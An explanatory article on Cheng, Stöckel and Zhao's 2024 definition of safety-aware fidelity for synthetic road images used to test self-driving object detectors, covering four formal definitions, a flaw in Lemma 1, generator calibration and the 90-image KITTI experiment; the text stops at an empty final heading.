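# Safety-aware fidelity of synthetic test images: the 2024 proposal by Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao

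## Why synthetic road images need a test of fidelity

Safety-aware fidelity measures how well a computer-made image of a road scene can stand in for a real photograph when engineers test a driving system for dangerous mistakes. Testers run the system on both images and compare the results only in the parts of the scene where a mistake could hurt someone. Whether or not it looks real to a person, a synthetic image counts as faithful if the system succeeds and fails on it where it would on the road.

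Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao proposed the measure, and a way to tune the source of the images to it, in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024). Chih-Hong Cheng, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, did the work while at the University of Hildesheim in Germany. Paul Stöckel was also at Hildesheim, and Xingyu Zhao was at the University of Warwick in England. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in February 2024 and revised it that May. The final version is on pages 2354 to 2361 of the proceedings of the 27th IEEE International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems, held in Edmonton, Canada, that year.

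Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao ask how much fidelity "is necessary for synthetic data to be deemed adequate for safety purposes". They propose four formal definitions of fidelity, ranging from similar pixels to the same dangerous mistakes, and run a small experiment on 90 photographs from KITTI, a public collection of road images recorded from a car. "Instance-level" in the title means that they judge one image at a time. They leave for later work whether a whole set of synthetic images has the right mix of scenes and how a drive unfolds from one moment to the next.

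### Testing a perception network on images no camera took

A self-driving car typically has separate software for perception, which turns sensor readings into a list of objects, planning, which chooses a path among them, and control, which turns the path into steering and braking. When the sensor is a camera, a neural network trained to detect objects usually handles perception. It takes in an image and outputs a set of boxes, each with a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. If the network outputs no box around a pedestrian, and no other sensor detects the pedestrian, the planner treats that stretch of road as empty.

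The system under test is the network whose behaviour the engineers want to know. It is already trained and does not change during testing, because the engineers are looking for its failures and not yet trying to correct them.

Testing automated driving on real roads is slow and risky. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that a developer would need hundreds of millions of kilometres to show, with statistical confidence, a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h around the clock would take almost seven years to cover 300 million kilometres, and a software update can oblige the developer to gather the evidence again. Road tests also expose other people to the failures the testers hope to find. In a simulator, testers can have a child run out from behind a parked van a thousand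 times, with slightly different timing each time, on many machines at once. Cheng and colleagues call virtual testing based on a catalogue of scenarios the norm in the car industry.

How well simulation works depends on which software is under test. A simulator can give a planner a list of objects, positions and speeds in roughly the form the planner would receive them anyway. A perception network needs pixels, so someone has to generate an image, and any difference between that image and a camera's output could make the network behave differently.

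The program that makes the image is the generator. Some generators are simulators built like video games, such as the open-source CARLA, which compute a picture from a three-dimensional model of a street. Others are generative AI models, which can work from a written prompt or from the outlines of another picture. Either way, the generator starts from a scenario description, a list of attributes with values that says what a scene contains. Take a road in the rain with one car close ahead and another far off. In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, with their labels slightly reworded, the description is

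{(near car, 1), (distant car, 1), (rain, 1)}

where 1 means that the thing is present. Nearly everything else stays open, from the colour of the near car to the height of the sun. Infinitely many real images fit the description, and the paper's name for all of them together is RW(*sd*), where *sd* is the scenario description and RW stands for the real world. Nobody can collect the whole set. In practice a tester makes do with whichever photographs in a dataset happen to fit.

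Given the same description, the generator returns a synthetic image, *g*(*sd*). Its look also depends on settings that the description does not mention, such as those of the virtual camera. Fidelity is a concern because *g*(*sd*) may fall outside RW(*sd*). In the rainy scene, the near car's tail lights might cast no reflection on the wet asphalt, or the spray behind its wheels might be missing. A person may not notice such a defect, but it might change the network's output.

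To test a synthetic image's fidelity, the tester needs a real image and a synthetic image that share one scenario description. The tester runs the same network on both and compares the outputs. However, the images are only guaranteed to match in what the description specifies. Both can show a near car, a distant car and rain, but the near car might be white in one and black in the other. A difference in the outputs may then be due to the car's color rather than to the image being synthetic.

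### Two ways a virtual test can mislead

Suppose that the network misses the near car in a real photograph of the rainy scene. An emergency brake that relied on the network would not engage. A virtual test should expose this fault, so the network should also miss the car in the synthetic image. If it detects the car there, the system could pass the test and still fail on the road. Cheng and colleagues call this a false negative, meaning that the network misses a safety-relevant object in the real image but detects it in the synthetic one. In a false positive, the network detects the object in the real image but misses it in the synthetic one.

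The terms are easy to misread because object-detection specialists normally call any missed object a false negative. Here, Cheng and colleagues are grading the virtual test, which should find faults in the network.

| Near car in the real image | Near car in the synthetic image | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Detected | A correct pass |
| Missed | Missed | A real fault, found |
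| Missed | Detected | A false negative |
| Detected | Missed | A false positive |

In the second row, the synthetic image counts as faithful even though the network makes a dangerous mistake on both the real and the synthetic image, because the synthetic image shows the tester a fault that also exists on the road. The distant car has no row because detecting a car that far away does not yet matter for emergency braking, so disagreement about it does not count against the synthetic image.

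One photograph from the experiment and its synthetic version show both errors. The photograph contains six cars near enough to matter, and the network detects four of them and misses two on the left. On the synthetic version it detects those two, which makes two false negatives. It also misses the leftmost car, which it had detected in the photograph, and this makes one false positive. Comparing only the totals, four cars detected and then five, would show a difference of one, although the network's answer changes for three cars.

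A false negative is clearly worse for safety than a false positive, because it leaves a fault in a system that then goes on the road with the testers' approval. Lambertenghi and colleagues speak of "false confidence". A false positive sends engineers looking for a fault in the system when the simulator caused the failure, and if they retrain the network to stop the false alarm, they may fit it to the simulator's quirks. People will also soon stop using a test that raises too many false alarms.

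Experiments suggest that simulation misleads in practice. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite some in which failures found in simulation carried over only partly to the physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Even a single simulator can produce different outcomes when testers repeat a run, which makes any comparison with reality harder to interpret.

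### Where research, industry and law stand

The general problem is called the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped the research on it, selecting from 4,195 publications 235 studies that measure the gap in tests of driving systems or try to narrow it. Of these studies, 76% address ways of narrowing the gap, mostly through work on perception and on the realism of scenes and other road users. Some procedure for validation or measurement is reported in 94%, but what they measured is less reassuring.

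The mapping sorts the metrics into families: the correspondence of sensor data and perception, the behaviour of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle, and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies, about a quarter, report metrics from more than one family. A study that uses metrics from one family can show, for instance, that its simulated images have become more like camera images without showing whether any test result would change. Even when a study reports an image metric alongside a collision count, this does not establish that the flaw in the image caused the difference in collisions. Lambertenghi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by comparing a camera recording with a similar simulated view. They mark four visible differences (overall appearance, the vehicle model, the road markings and the depiction of a road user) and add that the effect of these on test verdicts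 needs separate investigation.

The 2024 proposal partly closes that gap. It counts a difference in appearance only if the difference changes a detection that bears on safety, so the measure covers the step from image to network output. It doesn't cover later steps such as braking or a collision, because it compares two still images. In the mapping's own families, the measure belongs with perception.

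Professionals who test driving systems seem to think about fidelity in a similar way. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. The interviewees thought fidelity depends on purpose, so a simulator that is adequate for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception. They considered perception particularly difficult because light, shadows and sensor effects are costly to reproduce, and because perception errors spread to planning and control. The chief engineer of a vehicle manufacturer in China said it is hard even to assess the realism of images and point clouds, the three-dimensional measurements from laser scanners. None of the interviewees reported an established method for deciding when a test scenario is realistic enough.

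An engineer in Britain pointed out that a network can behave differently after engineers convert it from the software used in development and compress it to fit the car's computer. A virtual test of the development version might therefore mislead even with perfectly faithful images, because the network in the car is not quite the one tested.

Nine interviews are too few to show how common any of these views are. Song and colleagues reached seven of the nine people through existing contacts, and relied on the interviewees' accounts without inspecting the companies' tests. But regulators now also demand the attention to purpose that the interviewees insisted on.

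The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles in the European Union. A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must set out the credibility of its tools in a "simulation handbook". It must provide evidence on the level of fidelity its models require, justify the tolerance it allows between simulation and reality for the purpose of the test, and add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty of the simulated results. Approval also requires physical tests that the authority conducts or witnesses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking and left the requirements on simulation tools unchanged. A United Nations forum voted for a worldwide counterpart on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated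 Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The counterpart rests on a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It was not yet in force in early December 2026, because the United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July and they have six months to object. Blocking it takes objections from more than a fifth of them. The European Commission prescribes no figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree, so the manufacturer sets the threshold and defends it. One metric it may use is the detection rate, but this is a total, and a total would show a difference of only one car where the network's answers had changed for three.

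## Four definitions of a faithful synthetic image

In all four definitions, Cheng and colleagues call a synthetic image *x*ˢ, generated from a scenario description *sd*, faithful if at least one real image of the same description is close enough to it. The definitions differ in what has to be close: the pixels, the activations inside the network, the network's outputs, or only the part of the outputs that bears on safety. Below, *f* is the system under test, and its output on an image *x*, written *f*(*x*), is a long list of numbers that encodes boxes, classes and confidence scores.

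### Pixels, activations and outputs

A synthetic image has input-value fidelity if

∃ *x* ∈ RW(*sd*): Dᵢₙ(*x*ˢ, *x*) ≤ εᵢₙ

The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one". Dᵢₙ is a distance between two images, for instance the average difference between corresponding pixels, and εᵢₙ is a tolerance the tester picks. The network does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for every system under test.

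Testers cannot search the whole of RW(*sd*), the set of real images that fit the description, so they search the photographs in their dataset instead. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Cheng and Zhao co-wrote, points out that this substitution is conservative. The nearest photograph in the dataset cannot be closer to the synthetic image than the nearest image in the full set. If the tolerance is 0.10 and the nearest photograph in the dataset is 0.12 away, the synthetic image fails, even though a real image outside the dataset might be 0.08 away. An image that passes against the dataset also passes against the full set, as long as the photographs fit the description.

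Comparing images pixel by pixel can give a large difference even when the scene is the same. If the virtual camera sits slightly further left than the real one, for example, every edge shifts. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which sets out a method for arguing that AI-based systems are safe, calls direct pixel-to-pixel comparison infeasible because images have so many dimensions. But the definition leaves the choice of distance open. In their 2025 experiments, Safaei and colleagues used LPIPS, a score that compares images through the features of a neural network. To set the tolerances, they suggest measuring the distances between matched real images and taking, say, the 95th percentile.

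Latent-feature fidelity looks inside the system under test. A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and *f*ˡ(*x*) is the list at layer *l*. The tester selects a set of layers 𝓛 that excludes the last one. The synthetic image is faithful if

∃ *x* ∈ RW(*sd*): ∀ *l* ∈ 𝓛: Dₗₐₜ(*f*ˡ(*x*ˢ), *f*ˡ(*x*)) ≤ εₗₐₜ

where ∀ reads "for every". The order of the two symbols matters. One and the same real image has to match in all the selected layers, so a tester cannot match layer 3 to one photograph and layer 7 to another. Cheng and colleagues take similar activations as a hint that the network reaches its decision in the same way on both images. It is no more than a hint, because the remaining layers can amplify a small difference into a different output. Safaei and colleagues add that the comparison includes activations with no influence on the output,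 a weakness that their own measure, decisive-feature fidelity, is meant to avoid.

For output-value fidelity, only the network's final answer counts:

∃ *x* ∈ RW(*sd*): Dₒᵤₜ(*f*(*x*ˢ), *f*(*x*)) ≤ εₒᵤₜ

A synthetic image can have output-value fidelity even if the near car is white in it and black in the real image, provided the network draws nearly the same boxes with nearly the same scores for both. Those boxes and scores may be wrong in both cases. Output-value fidelity holds only for a given network, so a tester who changes the network has to check again.

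### When close pixels give close outputs

It is natural to expect that two images with nearly the same pixels will get nearly the same output. Lemma 1 in the paper gives a condition under which they must. It relies on local robustness, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines for classifiers: every image in some region around a given image gets the same label. Cheng and colleagues need a version for numerical outputs. Their network is locally robust around *x*ˢ, with bound εᵣ, if the following holds for every image *x*′, real or not:

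if Dᵢₙ(*x*ˢ, *x*′) < εᵣ, then the outputs *f*(*x*ˢ) and *f*(*x*′) are within the tolerance εₒᵤₜ of each other

The lemma is that if *x*ˢ has input-value fidelity with a tolerance εᵢₙ ≤ εᵣ, it also has output-value fidelity with tolerance εₒᵤₜ.

The proof starts from input-value fidelity, which means that some real image *x* in RW(*sd*) lies at most εᵢₙ from *x*ˢ. Since εᵢₙ is no larger than εᵣ, *x* is within the robustness bound, so the network's outputs on *x* and *x*ˢ are within εₒᵤₜ of each other. Output-value fidelity requires at least one such real image, so *x* satisfies it.

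As printed, the second step fails in one case, because robustness covers only distances strictly below εᵣ, while input-value fidelity also allows a distance equal to εᵣ. Suppose each image is a single pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the network outputs 0 for any brightness below 0.6 and 1 otherwise. A synthetic image with brightness 0.5 then has a robustness bound of 0.1. If the darkest real image of the scene has brightness 0.6, it is exactly 0.1 away. With εᵢₙ = 0.1, the synthetic image has input-value fidelity, yet the network outputs 0 for it and 1 for the real image. Requiring εᵢₙ < εᵣ fixes this, as does defining robustness with ≤, which *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), does. An exact tie will hardly ever occur with real photographs, so the error has no practical consequence.

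Cheng and colleagues use the lemma to explain a saying among self-driving car engineers, "photo-realistic is not real". They read "photo-realistic" as input-value fidelity and "not real" as the worry that the network's output may still differ. In their rewording, a photo-realistic image is guaranteed to be real only when the pixel difference lies within the local robustness bound. They compare the problem to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's output.

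The bound can be very small. According to Brau and colleagues, perturbations that are invisible on a screen can displace a detector's boxes or make them collapse. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) attacked SSD, one of the three detector designs that Cheng and colleagues tested, and made it miss objects that it had found in the unaltered images. Their illustration uses a perturbation of length 2, where length is the square root of the summed squared changes and each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 270,000 colour values of a 300-by-300-pixel image, this perturbation changes each value by about 0.004, or one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

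In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) trained ten generators to reproduce given target images. The best had an average error of 0.0918 per colour value, more than twenty times as large as the perturbation that hid objects from SSD. The targets were computer-made, so this error does not include the difference between computer-made images and photographs.

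The comparison is limited because an attacker searches for the most harmful change, whereas a generator's errors are undirected. Brau and colleagues note that such harmful perturbations rarely arise by chance unless they are large. An image far outside the robustness bound may well get the right output, but Lemma 1 does not guarantee it. Testers also seldom know where the bound lies. Lébé and colleagues describe provable defences for object detectors as "still at an early stage", since the steps that match and filter boxes make proofs difficult. The lemma is therefore more useful as a warning about pixel closeness than for approving images, and testers who care about the outputs would do better to compare them directly.

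### From outputs to safety-relevant attributes

Output-value fidelity treats every part of the output alike. Cheng and colleagues give the example of low-speed driving with a pedestrian 200 metres away, whose outline the generator cannot draw properly. The network's outputs on the real and synthetic images may differ as a result, but the difference does not affect safety at that moment. To exclude it formally, they need to specify which parts of the output matter.

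Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao start from the scenario description, which for the rainy scene lists a near car, a distant car and rain. The system is an emergency brake whose network detects cars. The prediction-influencing attributes, pia(*sd*), are those that the network may perceive, here the two cars. Rain is excluded because this network does not report the weather. The name is misleading, since rain can influence what a network detects. The safety-influencing attributes, sia(*sd*), are the prediction-influencing ones that could cause a safety concern if the network got them wrong, here only the near car.

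The network outputs boxes and scores, so Cheng and colleagues add an interpretation function, inter(*x*, *f*, *sd*), which rewrites the output as a scenario description. It replaces the values of the prediction-influencing attributes with what the network found and copies the rest from *sd*. Two images are then alike in output safety, written *f*(*x*) ≡ₛ *f*(*x*′), if

sia(inter(*x*, *f*, *sd*)) = sia(inter(*x*′, *f*, *sd*))

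In the paper's example, the network finds no car at all in the real image, while in the synthetic image it misses only the distant one. The interpretation function gives

- real image: {(near car, 0), (distant car, 0), (rain, 1)}
- synthetic image: {(near car, 1), (distant car, 0), (rain, 1)}

Keeping only the safety-influencing attribute leaves {(near car, 0)} for the real image and {(near car, 1)} for the synthetic one. These differ, so the images are not alike in output safety. They would have been alike if the network had missed the near car in both images, or if it had found the near car in both, even if it found the distant car in only one.

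Safety-aware fidelity then follows the pattern of the other three:

∃ *x* ∈ RW(*sd*): *f*(*x*ˢ) ≡ₛ *f*(*x*)

The formula has no tolerance, because the attributes either match or do not. It also applies to the whole set of real images, not one pair. The synthetic image in the example disagrees with that real image, but it still has safety-aware fidelity if the network detects the near car in at least one other real image with a near car, a distant car and rain.

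### Is safety-aware fidelity the weaker requirement?

Cheng and colleagues' definitions allow an image to have output-value fidelity without safety-aware fidelity. Safety-aware fidelity is therefore not always a relaxation of output-value fidelity, although they introduce it as one.

Neither output-value fidelity nor safety-aware fidelity implies the other. Detectors usually report an object only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, say 0.5. Suppose the near car scores 0.51 in the synthetic image and 0.49 in every real image of the scene, and the outputs are otherwise identical. The scores differ by 0.02, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the synthetic image has output-value fidelity. But it lacks safety-aware fidelity, because the interpretation function turns 0.51 into (near car, 1) and 0.49 into (near car, 0). If the scores were 0.55 and 0.95 instead, they would differ by more than the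 tolerance, but the network would report the car both times, so the image would have safety-aware fidelity without output-value fidelity.

Scores do cross the threshold in ordinary video. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on object detection on small devices, describes "detector flicker", in which the score of an object confidently detected in one frame can drop below the threshold in the next because of a change in light, blur or a partial obstruction, even though the object is still visible.

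Safety-aware fidelity is a true relaxation if the tester applies the threshold before comparing outputs and tolerates no difference between them, because two identical lists of detected objects must agree on the near ones. A tester who compares raw scores cannot assume that this relaxation holds. In the experiment, Cheng and colleagues count inconsistent predictions for both kinds of fidelity, and the safety-aware count is lower every time. This is expected if both counts use detections after the threshold and the safety-aware count leaves out the objects too small to matter.

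### What a clean synthetic test guarantees

In the abstract of the published paper, Cheng and colleagues say they aim to ensure that tests on synthetic data can reveal real safety issues, and that a test revealing none "can provide a strong safety guarantee in real-world behavior". Their definition supports the first aim but not the second. The argument for this is logical and does not depend on any experiment.

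Suppose the network detects the near car in 90% of the real images of the rainy scene and misses it in 10%. The generator makes one synthetic image of the scene. Whether the network detects or misses the car in that image, some real image gives the same result, so the synthetic image is faithful. A generator that always drew the near car in its most visible form could therefore get a perfect fidelity score with no misses in testing, even though the network missed one such car in ten on the road.

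Real scenes produce such mixtures. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) describes a pedestrian walking along a pavement, at times partly hidden by plants. SurroundOcc, a network that maps which parts of the space around the car are occupied, misses the pedestrian in two of five consecutive frames. A description such as "pedestrian on the pavement, plants at the roadside" fits all five frames.

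To give a guarantee, the definition would need a converse, a condition that covers all real images instead of one. The simplest version replaces ∃ with ∀:

∀ *x* ∈ RW(*sd*): *f*(*x*ˢ) ≡ₛ *f*(*x*)

If this condition held, a detection in the synthetic image would mean a detection in every real image of the scene. In the 90/10 case it can't hold, however good the generator is, because the result on one synthetic image can't match both the hits and the misses. The condition therefore restricts the network as well as the image, since the network has to give the same safety-relevant answer for every image in RW(*sd*).

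A more attainable condition applies to the generator as a whole. For every real image of the scene, the generator should be able to produce, from the same description, at least one synthetic image on which the network gives the same safety-relevant answer. Every miss on the road would then have a synthetic counterpart, but testers would still have to find it, and a clean result on a handful of images would be weak evidence of safety. Testers could conclude that the network passes on every real image only if it passed on every image the generator can produce from the description.

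Using a finite dataset is no longer conservative under either condition. One agreeing photograph proves that an agreeing real image exists, but even many of them can't prove that the next one will agree. If the network misses the near car in 10% of real images, there is still about a 35% chance that it will detect the car in all of ten photographs drawn at random.

Cheng and colleagues call their definition "one-sided", a choice they made for simplicity. The network's behavior on a synthetic image must be reproducible in the real world, but the reverse is not required. The definition thus excludes the false positives of virtual testing, which are synthetic misses that never happen on the road, but permits false negatives, which are misses on the road that no synthetic image reproduces. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Cheng and other co-authors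 judge that simulated failures which never occur on the road may be tolerable, while hazards missed in simulation are catastrophic. By that standard, the 2024 definition protects against the less serious error.

Their measurements are better than the definition in this respect. They compare each synthetic image only with its matched photograph, so a false negative counts as an error even if it would have matched the network's result on some other photograph. Safaei and colleagues, who also used fixed matched pairs in 2026, call their framework "a validation diagnostic rather than a standalone safety certificate", which is a fair description of the 2024 measure too. A low count of inconsistent predictions is evidence that the generator reproduces the network's mistakes on the photographs in the dataset, but the guarantee in the abstract would need evidence about all photographs outside it.

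### The unfinished definition of a safety concern

Safety-aware fidelity depends on which attributes count as safety-influencing, and Cheng and colleagues admit that they do not precisely define "safety concerns". In place of a definition, their experiment uses the size of an object's bounding box. They also assume that if two images have the same safety-relevant attributes, the car will make the same decision and any danger will be the same.

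The assumption depends on how well the description captures what matters for safety. For example, the network could place a near car in the correct lane in one image and one lane too far left in the other. Both outputs become (near car, 1), though a planner might brake for only one of them. The network could also detect a pedestrian who isn't there. The interpretation function fills in only attributes that the description lists, so unless the description includes (pedestrian, 0), the comparison omits the false detection and any needless emergency stop it would cause. Whether a distant object matters also depends on speed, which is why Cheng and colleagues limit their remark about the pedestrian 200 metres away to low-speed driving.

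They conclude that the importance of a well-designed scenario description language "can not be underestimated", evidently meaning that it is hard to overstate. A more detailed language would also make the one-sided definition stricter. If the description of the pavement scene recorded how much of the pedestrian the plants hide, frames where the detector finds the pedestrian and frames where it doesn't might fall under different descriptions. A detection in a synthetic image could then no longer satisfy the definition by matching an easier frame. However, adding detail reduces the number of photographs that fit each description, eventually to one.

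## Tuning the generator and the experiment on 90 road images

When a network behaves differently on real and synthetic images of the same scene, engineers can change the images or retrain the network using domain adaptation, a family of training methods for adapting a network to a new kind of image. Cheng and colleagues change the images, because a tester wants to know how the existing network behaves. They call this calibration, which elsewhere in machine learning usually means adjusting a network's confidence scores to match how often it is right.

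### A filter placed after the generator

A commercial simulator may be a black box whose workings the tester cannot see or alter. Cheng and colleagues get around this by splitting the generator *g* in two. *G* is the original program, which they leave alone. *C* is the calibrator, which takes the finished image and returns an altered one of the same size, so that the network can still read it:

*g*(*sd*) = *C*(*G*(*sd*); θ)

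Here θ stands for the calibrator's adjustable parameters. The calibrator can be a neural network or something as simple as a brightness filter.

To choose θ, the tester collects matched pairs, each with a real image *x* and a synthetic image *G*(*sd*) that share a scenario description, and solves

minimise over θ: Σ loss( sia(inter(*x*, *f*, *sd*)), sia(inter(*C*(*G*(*sd*); θ), *f*, *sd*)) )

where Σ adds up the losses of all the pairs. For each pair, the tester runs the network *f* on the photograph and on the filtered synthetic image, rewrites both outputs as scenario descriptions, keeps the safety-influencing attributes and compares them. Any search method will do, from trying every combination on a grid to genetic programming. The same procedure works for the other three kinds of fidelity if the tester swaps in their distances.

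Cheng and colleagues suggest two losses. One is 1 if the two lists of attributes differ anywhere and 0 if they are identical. The other adds up the absolute differences between the values. Take the photograph with six near cars, and number the cars so that car 1 is the leftmost and cars 2 and 3 are the two that the network misses in the photograph. With 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss, the network's results are

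- photograph: (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)
- synthetic image: (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

The lists differ, so the 0-or-1 loss is 1. The summed loss is 3, because the values for cars 1, 2 and 3 each differ by 1. Suppose a new filter setting makes the network miss cars 2 and 3 in the synthetic image as well. The summed loss falls to 1, but the 0-or-1 loss stays at 1 because the values for car 1 still differ. A search can therefore use the summed loss to detect partial improvement.

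The experiment measures the number of inconsistent predictions, which is the sum of false negatives and false positives, so it corresponds to the summed loss. It cannot be the 0-or-1 loss, because that loss is at most 90 on 90 pairs and all the totals are above 100.

### The photographs, the copies and the detectors

Cheng and colleagues removed repetitive images from KITTI by hand and randomly selected 90 of the rest. They made four synthetic sets of 90 images each. Three of the sets are altered versions of the photographs, and the results below are for these three.

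They made Syn_Carla by restyling the photographs to look like images from the CARLA simulator, using an online service for neural style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another. CARLA itself did not build any of the scenes. They made the other two sets with ControlNet, which *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced as a way to guide an image generator with more than a written prompt. For Syn_CN_Canny, they guided the generator with a drawing of the edges in each photograph, produced by a standard method called Canny edge detection. For Syn_CN_Depth, they used a depth map, which records how far away each point in the scene is.

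Cheng and colleagues started from photographs so that both images of a pair would show the same scene. Engineers would normally start from a simulator's picture and make it look more real. Starting from photographs largely avoids mismatches such as a white car in one image and a black one in the other, and any that remain come from the generator.

The experiment tested three ready-made object detectors: SSD300, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. PyTorch, the software library that supplies them, lists their average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and classifying objects, as 25.1, 37.0 and 39.2. Those scores are for COCO, a collection of everyday photographs on which the detectors were also trained. A carmaker's detector, trained on road images from its own cameras, might respond differently to the same synthetic images.

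Cheng and colleagues decided which objects matter for safety by setting a threshold on bounding-box area and treating anything smaller as too far away to be dangerous. In the photograph with the six near cars, this excludes several more in the distance. They call the rule "an oversimplified substitute for a comprehensive safety analysis", which is fair, because a box can be small for reasons other than distance. A car seen from behind is about 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, and a pedestrian about 0.5 by 1.7. Because a pedestrian fills less of the image than a car at the same distance, a threshold that excludes cars beyond 30 metres would also exclude pedestrians beyond about 17 metres, a distance that a vehicle at 50 km/h covers in 1.2 seconds.

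The scenario descriptions in this part of the experiment are implicit. Cheng and colleagues divide each image into a grid of cells and treat the presence of a large object in a cell as one safety-influencing attribute. This works as long as the objects are in the same places in both images.

### Which synthetic images came closest

For each detector and each set, Cheng and colleagues tried many settings of three simple filters, for contrast, brightness and sharpness. The table gives the total number of inconsistent predictions at the best and worst settings for safety-aware fidelity. The third column lists the three filter factors, in that order, at the best setting, and the last column shows how far the best total is below the worst.

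| Detector | Synthetic set | Best setting | Best total | Worst total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | Syn_Carla | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 105 | 130 | 19% |
| SSD300 | Syn_CN_Canny | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 107 | 117 | 9% |
| SSD300 | Syn_CN_Depth | 1.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 240 | 256 | 6% |
| Faster R-CNN | Syn_Carla | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 215 | 244 | 12% |
| Faster R-CNN | Syn_CN_Canny | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 475 | 512 | 7% |
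| Faster R-CNN | Syn_CN_Depth | 1.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 592 | 610 | 3% |
| FCOS | Syn_Carla | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 105 | 123 | 15% |
| FCOS | Syn_CN_Canny | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 216 | 231 | 6% |
| FCOS | Syn_CN_Depth | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 230 | 240 | 4% |

Syn_Carla generally ranks as the most faithful set and Syn_CN_Depth as the least. With Faster R-CNN the order is clear, since even the worst setting for Syn_Carla gives about half as many inconsistencies as the best for Syn_CN_Canny. With SSD300, the ranges for Syn_Carla and Syn_CN_Canny overlap, so which one looks better can depend on the filter setting.

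Cheng and colleagues mention the t-test and the U-test as ways to check whether one set is significantly better than another, but omit the check "for simplicity". The standard U-test assumes independent samples, but all three sets come from the same 90 photographs, so a test for paired data would suit the design better.

The ranking may also reflect how much of the photograph each method started with, rather than the quality of the generators. The sets rank roughly in that order. Style transfer starts from the complete photograph, an edge drawing keeps the outlines but discards most of the shading, and a depth map loses even the markings on a flat surface. A simulator that builds the scene from a description has no photograph to start from, so the good result for Syn_Carla is not evidence that CARLA's own pictures would do as well.

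Totals for different detectors are hard to compare, because a detector that found nothing in any image would have a perfect total of zero. Faster R-CNN has about twice as many inconsistencies on Syn_Carla as SSD300, but this does not mean that the images suit it less well. Interpreting the difference would require knowing how many safety-relevant objects there were and how many of them each detector found in the photographs, and the paper gives neither number.

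### How much the tuning gained

The search covered factors from 0.8 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1 for each of the three filters, giving 125 settings (5 × 5 × 5). The filters come from a Python library for image processing. According to the documentation of Pillow's ImageEnhance module, a factor of 1.0 leaves the image unchanged, and lower factors move it towards grey for contrast, black for brightness and blur for sharpness.

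The best setting gives 3% to 19% fewer inconsistencies than the worst. The gain from tuning should be measured from the unfiltered image, with all three factors at 1.0, because nobody would start from the worst setting. The unfiltered image was one of the 125 settings, so its total lies between the two extremes, but Cheng and colleagues do not report it. For SSD300 on Syn_Carla, tuning may have removed as many as 25 inconsistencies or almost none. They have put their images, code and results in a public repository, so someone else should be able to work out the missing number.

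In eight of the nine rows, the best setting has a sharpness of 0.8, the blurriest allowed, and in the ninth the contrast is at its lower limit. Better settings may therefore lie outside the range searched. A wider search would take little effort and might find larger gains. It could also show that the filters can't do much more, since they alter the whole picture at once and can't redraw a badly shaped car.

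The best setting also depends on the detector. On Syn_Carla, FCOS does best with the highest contrast and SSD300 with the lowest. A team that replaces its detector would therefore have to calibrate again.

Cheng and colleagues ran the same search for output-value fidelity, which also counts disagreements about small, distant objects. The best settings for the two kinds of fidelity coincide in three of the nine cases, and so do the worst. The researchers conclude that tuning for safety is not the same as tuning for output in general. The evidence for this is stronger for Faster R-CNN than for the other two detectors. At one setting on Syn_Carla, Faster R-CNN has 516 inconsistencies, of which 244 bear on safety, so the size threshold removes more than half. At one setting on Syn_CN_Canny, SSD300 has 120 inconsistencies, of which 117 bear on safety. When the two counts are this close, a few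 detections could change which setting ranks first.

Chance matters for the main comparison too. Cheng and colleagues call the differences between the best and worst settings significant, but report no test. For Faster R-CNN on Syn_CN_Depth, the totals are 592 and 610. If 100 objects changed between consistent and inconsistent from one setting to the other, each as likely to improve as to get worse, the net change would have a standard deviation of 10. A difference of 18 would then be unremarkable for the two most extreme of 125 settings. The real number of changes is unknown, and the same difference would be more convincing if fewer objects changed.

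The search also chose the best setting using the same 90 pairs that supplied its score. The lowest of 125 totals is partly luck, so the winning setting would probably do somewhat worse on new photographs. The effect may be small with only three parameters, but a neural network used as the calibrator could fit the 90 pairs closely and fail on others. The usual remedy is to score the chosen setting on pairs that were not used to choose it. Safaei and colleagues did this in 2025, holding back 425 of 2,126 pairs and reporting results for the uncalibrated images for comparison, though they tested networks that steer or mark out the road and its lanes.

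### Why a lower total can hide more faults

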